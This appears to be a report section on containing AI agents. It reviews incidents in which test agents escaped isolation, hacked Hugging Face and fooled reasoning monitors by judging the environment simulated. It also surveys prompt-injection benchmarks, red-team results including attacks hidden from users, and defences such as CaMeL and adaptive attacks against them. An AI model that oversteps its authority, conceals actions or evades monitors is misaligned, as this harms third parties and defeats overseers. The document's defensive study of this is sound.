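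Several experiments led to this change. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the rest of the task were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because in most reruns from the same transcript it continued the attack. Opus 4.7 responded better to information, and was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

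The operational and alignment explanations are compatible. Better judgement by the models would have prevented the harm, and Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. For a containment standard, isolation is easier to specify and inspect than the models' judgement.

Monitoring has a similar weakness when it relies on the model's own account. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. A monitor should have independent information about which systems are real, such as a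 list of the addresses that belong to the exercise.

### Isolation that did not hold

The clearest containment failure happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that would normally block high-risk cyber activity (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access and could obtain software only through a controlled internal service.

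The isolation failed, and from 8 July agents reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live infrastructure. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one server cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs was among those affected.

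Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, which operated the agents, noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face incident the next day. Third parties had no way to identify the organisation behind the agents, so Hugging Face was investigating the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face could shut the agents out and replace its credentials, but it could not undo the copying of its private code.

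OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in the shared internal service, and an internal team saw some agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced this to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added new restrictions. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet the next day.

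The missing limits were partly technical and partly organisational. The controls depended too much on one another, and OpenAI now lists independent controls among its security lessons. But by 27 June the company had an alert, staff to investigate it and the ability to end the test. It had no rule that an agent's attempt to move through the network was reason enough to stop the test. Reports of the agents' messages had also not made clear to the leaders responsible for incidents why the messages mattered. In their October practices, the US agencies call for a quick way to terminate an agent's activity, but this helps only if someone decides to use it.

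Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and agents being tested on hacking will set off many alerts. That is a reason to decide in advance which alerts stop a run, because a person on call who has to weigh each alert against the disruption to research is likely to let some serious ones through.

OpenAI deactivated the research model and tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow its research. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to assess the agents' behaviour. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, including regular automated attempts to break its defences.

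### Tasks with no permitted solution

Several of these agents overstepped their authority after they ran out of permitted options, or appeared to. The gym assistant was trying to reserve classes before the rules allowed it. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching its fictional target, and the internal research model began scanning the internet for the same reason. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task but could not. OpenAI's first warning, in May, came from an agent whose spreadsheet task required online files it had no permitted way to open.

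In a number of AISI's runs, errors in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but notes that the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

Theories of access control are of little help with this problem because they cover what an agent may do, not what should happen when its permitted options run out. A deployer can give the agent a way to report that it cannot finish, and make sure that the report ends the task instead of triggering another attempt. AISI now also checks that the intended route to a solution works. Before releasing a model, Anthropic now also runs a test that has no permitted solution.

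Ordinary tasks are often blocked because a class fills up, a supplier stops replying or a password expires. People usually report the problem and wait. An agent with broad permissions and an instruction to get the job done may keep looking for another way, so the limits on its access matter most when its normal method fails.

### Rates, unreported cases and harmless outcomes

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found serious incidents in seven runs after searching roughly 481 million transcripts. AISI's agents all had open internet access and a hacking task, while many of the tests in Anthropic's collection had nothing to do with hacking. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, so a company cannot use either to estimate how often an agent that pays its invoices will exceed its authority. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour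 is in other settings.

The tests also differed from normal use because the testers had removed safeguards. Anthropic calculates that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents, and considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The gym case shows that an agent can exceed its authority even when its task does not involve hacking, but a single news report is not enough to establish how common this is.

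Some incidents probably remain undiscovered. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and its first search, of 141,006 runs, missed the January incident. The two affected companies it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A business with incomplete logs could not do such a search at all, and one that finds an incident may have no duty to report it.

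Case reports also omit most cases in which no harm occurred. An agent may exceed its permissions without changing anything important, or a limit may stop it before anyone notices the attempt. AISI's count is unusually informative because it includes failed attacks. Most deployers have no reason to publish figures on payments blocked by a cap or messages blocked by a filter, so nobody can tell from reported incidents alone how often limits succeed.

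## Experiments on agents' unauthorised actions and on the limits meant to stop them

In an experiment, researchers set up every attempt, so they can count how many succeed and repeat them with a limit in place, which readers of incident reports can't do. Most of these experiments test prompt injection. The more useful ones also measure how much ordinary work the agent completes, because a limit can stop every attack by making the agent useless.

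### How a prompt-injection benchmark works

Much of the later work builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard set of tests, that simulates an office suite, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has tools, ordinary user tasks and attackers' goals. At the bank, for instance, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers plant the attacker's instruction in material the agent has to read, such as an email. They pair every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, producing 629 test cases from 97 user tasks.

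When a run ends, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see what the agent changed. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because planted text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three figures:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack
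- the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether it can achieve the goal at all. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, possibly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. With no attack, models at that time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

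### Red-teaming competitions

A fixed set of attacks shows only how an agent handles those attacks. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, tests a wider range. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and attacks succeeded against every model for every targeted behaviour.

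The rates below are higher because they divide successes by user sessions rather than by attempts.

| Policy broken | Attacker wrote to the agent directly | Attacker planted text in material the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, such as leaking private data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Conflicting objectives, such as adopting an unauthorised goal | 7.0% | No figure |
| Prohibited content, such as malicious code | 4.8% | 15.9% |
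| Prohibited actions through tools | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text produced prohibited actions, which matter most for containment, almost nine times as often as direct requests did. This is a reason to limit what an agent reads as well as what it can do. The actions included purchases, and in one scenario attackers got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though the organisers had told it that its user was 14.

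A later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also tested whether attacks could be hidden from the user. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

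Someone who supervises an agent by reading its replies would miss attacks like these. The attacks would appear in the record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A spending cap or an allowlist works even when nobody notices the attack.

The rates are an upper bound for attacks that take a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would first have to find out details such as which tools the agent has.

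### Results for 2026 models

Models released in 2026 resist planted instructions much better. Anthropic reported that, in its tests of agent safety, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is excellent, but even if the scenarios are a fair sample of the web, it is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%.

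Instructions planted in content that an agent processes remain more dangerous than direct requests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of attacks through chat and 3.77% of those planted in content.

Safeguards around the model can provide most of an agent's protection against hijacking. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, running on Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A certificate that covered only the model would therefore be weak evidence of how secure a customer's agent is.

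Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the agent evidently resists attacks much better in some situations than in others. For an agent that accepts email from anyone, the figure for a hundred attempts is the relevant one. Of three developers whose disclosures VentureBeat compared, only one had published how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts.

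Even results from the same organiser can be hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so a model's score depends partly on the round. A standard that set a pass mark would have to specify the scenarios, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

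### Agents that nobody attacked

Incidents in summer 2026 showed that agents can exceed their authority without an outsider's help. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a comparison by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with Astra, also describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. The results are compatible because they come from different tests. A score of zero applies only to the situations tested, so anyone relying on it needs to know what those situations were.

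Agents can also do harm without breaking any rule, by not checking work that nobody assigned them to check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

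No software could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $108,000. Discharging the other 73 costs $36,500, so the average cost is at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to trade safety against cost, and the experiment measured how they balanced the two.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of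 the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. All the agents ran on Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

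Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. The programmers in the experiment already shared a workspace where they could all edit files, so the safety lead gained no extra access. But a deployer who follows least privilege by confining each agent to its own part of the system would have to make an exception and give the lead wider permissions. Requiring an independent service to attest to the system's safety before release would avoid that exception.

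### Experiments with money

Experiments on payments have mostly tested whether an attacker can make an agent send money. Narisetty and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to test Progent, software that checks each tool call against rules on permitted tools and inputs. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, Progent reduced attack success from 19.0% to 1.9%. Under attack, the agent completed 31.9% of its banking tasks with or without Progent. In the Slack setting, Progent reduced attack success from 58.3% to 10.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8%.

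One possible reason for the difference is that a payment has only a few inputs to check, mainly the payee and the amount. The evidence is thin because the test covered only eight user tasks in each setting. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

Attack success rates don't measure how much money is lost, because a stolen $20 and a stolen $20,000 each count as one success. If an agent follows 1.9% of 100 planted payment instructions, it makes about two wrong payments, and the loss depends on its spending limits. A cap that let a small payment through would not improve the attack success rate, even if it prevented nearly all of the loss. A test of payment agents should therefore report the money lost as well as the number of successful attacks.

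Agents can also waste money on purchases that their users authorised. Without being hijacked, an agent can buy a poor product from an approved seller and stay within its budget. AgentDojo's bank does not cover this kind of harm, but *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, does. It provides an open-source simulated market in which agents for synthetic customers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete sales. The simulation measures how much both sides gain from trading and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

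### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Some defences against planted instructions change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after every tool result or by marking untrusted text. Others use a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise planted instructions so that software can remove them. A third group enforces rules on the agent's actions from outside the model, without having to recognise the attack. The best-known example of this third group is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

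Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a message channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but none of the messages, writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program and calls the tool that reads the channel.
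3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tool call and its labels against a fixed rule, which either allows or refuses the call.

Text planted in the channel cannot add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing that text. The planted text can still cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the check in step 5 is meant to catch. A sandbox has no such check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

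Bob's real address would have the same label as the attacker's, since both come from the channel, so a rule that refuses addresses from the channel would also block the legitimate message. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user to approve the action, which makes the user a target for the attacker and leads to approval fatigue. A deployer could avoid many of these requests by giving the interpreter a trusted staff directory to check addresses against.

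CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it with CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of all the orders in which the steps could happen, then tests each rule against every path. One of its rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The rule allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. When a program breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the path that broke it and tries again before any action is taken, so nothing has to be undone.

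Rules of this kind can also cover sequences of actions, which helps when actions are harmful only in combination. For instance, an agent may have to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, or close every incident ticket it opens. Applied strictly, the payment rule would also block AgentDojo's task of paying a bill from a file, because the file contains the recipient and amount. The deployer's own list of payees and expected amounts could supply trusted values instead.

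### What the limits cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL appears to reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) used AgentDojo results to conclude that CaMeL balances security and usefulness much better than defences based on prompts or training.

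However, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this. It also includes helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, an older model, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

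| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
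| ProtectAI | Classifier | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to resist injection | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Picks the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls, updates its rules | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks changes to the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from the data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

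Changes to the prompt kept the agent useful but stopped few attacks. PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped nearly all attacks, but they also removed helpful instructions because they could not distinguish them from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 missed many attacks, and when it detected one, it discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its planning model had to write the whole program before it had information about what the task would involve.

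DRIFT had the best results of the systems that enforce rules outside the model, though it completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign a more practical compromise, but attacks against it succeeded 9% of the time, which would be a high rate for an agent that reads email from strangers and can make payments.

This test probably overstates how much outside rules would hinder agents in a business with settled procedures, for two reasons. Tool Filter and Progent worked out the permissions automatically from each request, whereas a company that runs the same process every day can write them once by hand. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask were failing their tasks. The results therefore do not show how well these limits work when a person can approve exceptions.

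Agents that operate a screen are an even harder case, because CaMeL's planning model cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a much longer program, with a branch for each thing that might appear. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system retained 28% of the undefended agent's performance on a single attempt, and 57% if a task counted as complete when any of five attempts succeeded. The higher figure assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt, and on a live account the failed attempts could also have changed things.

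Attackers could not add actions to the program, but they could influence which branch it followed. For instance, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could send the agent to a malicious website, and the extra checks that Foerster and colleagues added did not reliably prevent this. The researchers also found that performance depended mainly on the planning model and much less on the model that operated the screen. Separating plan from data may therefore reduce performance less as planning models improve.

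### Attackers who adapt

Defences that try to recognise malicious text have often failed once attackers learned to work around them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defences raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

Ma, Li and colleagues automated this kind of test in *AutoDojo* (2026). Their software revises the planted text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success rose from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. DRIFT relies partly on a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks generally worked better against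 defences with such a component. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an attack specifically to get around Progent. It succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack, but the lower rate may mean only that the new attack was weak. They did not test an attack that uses the agent as a confused deputy, reaching its goal entirely through permitted actions.

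Progent's effect on how many tasks an agent completes varies widely between experiments. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o, it reduced that share from 53.3% to 6.7%. Longer tasks with more tools gave Progent's automatic rules more chances to block something the agent needed. A deployer should therefore measure how a limit affects its own tasks rather than rely on a published figure.

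Ma and colleagues found that attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. With no defence, the standard attack hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of open-ended cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups of more specific requests. With the PIGuard defence in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of open-ended cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones.

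Progent and DRIFT kept attack success rates at or below 11% for every type of request. On many open-ended tasks they allowed the agent only to read, so it could not make the change the attacker wanted. A deployer can set the same limit by hand, letting an agent write or pay only when the user has named the action.

### What simulations leave out

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which may partly explain Mythos 5.1's low attack rate in AISI's simulations. Familiarity with a benchmark can also make a model look safer than it is. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained many newer models on the standard AgentDojo attack, and Ma and colleagues found that this attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases. A low attack success rate on a public test with fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of security.

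The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000 in prizes. A criminal who took control of a large company's payment agent could steal far more, and so would have reason to spend longer on the attack. The organisers also limited attackers to a single exchange, so the results do not cover attacks that build up over several messages.

Other simplifications make agents look more vulnerable than they are. AgentDojo puts some of its planted text in the main body of a website, where an outsider usually could not write. AgentDyn instead puts it in an advertising banner, which anyone can buy. Most simulations also lack the people and systems that might stop an attack in practice, such as a bank's fraud department or a supplier who phones to query an odd order.

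An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed once they reach the agent. To estimate losses, a deployer also needs to know how often attacks arrive, which permissions the agent has at the time and how quickly someone notices. Only records from agents in ordinary use can provide that information.

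## How agents are used and supervised in practice

The largest published records of agents in ordinary use come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and sells other companies access to its models for their own agents. Outside researchers have counted public tools, indexed agent products and studied how people respond when an agent asks for approval.

### What agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The company sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the API that customers' software uses to call its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so there it measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

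Half of these stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were only part of the cause.

People also loosened their control as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing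 too much (17%). The interruption rate therefore mostly measures people steering the work, and it can't be used to tell how often they prevented harm. Interrupting also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

A Claude model classified each sampled tool call from its context. It labeled 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer, and found signs of human involvement in 73%. That share was higher for simple tasks (87%) than for complex ones (67%).

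Anthropic's data cover far more real work than any outside study could, but outsiders cannot check them, and they cover only Anthropic's models. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit, because manual checks showed that the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, although some customers may review an agent's work later without Anthropic seeing it. Anthropic also could not distinguish real actions from tests, or link customers' calls into sessions, so it could not see harm that builds up over several steps. The 0.8% is a share of calls, not of agents, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times a day affects that figure far more than an agent that sends a few emails.

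*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the tools available to agents instead of their actions. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for use through the Model Context Protocol. A language model sorted the tools by what they do, and human checkers agreed with it in 81% of cases. About half the tools (50.6%) only read data, 13.4% help the agent analyse or plan, and 36.0% act on something outside the model. The share of downloads that went to this last group rose from 27% to 65% over the period. The number of servers offering tools that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

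Downloads measure installations, and a developer may install a tool once and never use it. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and the data exclude private tools. The figures are better evidence of what developers are trying out than of what agents do every day. They still matter for containment because much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Unlike permission to use a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, which has a fairly clear meaning, permission to use a browser limits little unless the deployer also restricts which sites the agent can reach and what it can do there.

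### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent edition, covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers searched public documents and asked the developers for corrections, but did not test the agents. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. According to the index's website, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

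Developers documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents. Seven agents had published, stable identifiers that let websites recognise them, while six identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that sites could verify where they came from. If an agent damaged a website, the site's operator would usually have trouble finding out whose agent it was, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

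Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others worked autonomously but had no documented way to do so, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Agents may have controls that public documents don't mention, so these counts measure disclosure. But customers comparing products before buying often have little other information.

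### Whether organisations could stop an AI system

Using a stop control in an emergency also requires someone who knows how. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In the poll, 56% did not know (ISACA, *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 2026), 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). The poll also found that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems (IDM, *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*). Only 36% of organisations required human approval for most AI-generated actions (BriefGlance, *AI Security Lags*).

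ISACA sells training and certificates in IT governance, so it has some interest in finding a gap. Its question about halting covered any AI system, including chatbots that cannot act, and respondents who didn't know the answer may have colleagues who do. The poll is therefore weak evidence about how many organisations could stop an agent. It is better evidence that many have not rehearsed doing so, since an auditor or security manager would probably have heard of a drill. Even 60 minutes is a long time to leave an agent running. The hypothetical purchasing agent, which makes 60 payments of $200 each per hour, would spend $12,000 in that time.

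### Why people stop reading approval requests

Critics of approval gates argue that agents will produce more requests than people can handle, and that people who face too many requests approve them automatically. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) makes the first argument, predicting that companies will deploy agents by the thousands, but there is more evidence for the second.

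Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking before it runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

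Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them a coding exercise to find out whether people notice a bad request. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

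The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. Neither point explains why people did worse as the session went on. Either tiredness or habit might explain the decline, but the effect on a deployer is the same.

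*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from people who review code written by agents. It followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews on GitHub in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposed changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

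Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. Even the final approval rate is far below the 97% for permission prompts. People seem to give finished work more attention than requests that interrupt them in the middle of a task.

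Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the command only names a script, the user approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files.

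### Approval kept for a few irreversible actions

Defenders of approval gates can argue that people should approve only the few actions that cannot be undone. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, 1,000 actions require about eight approvals. Many users already treat such actions differently. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. Practitioners were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much stricter about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions.

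In Claude Code's records, users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to build something rather than about safety, but they still show that people are reading what they are asked to approve.

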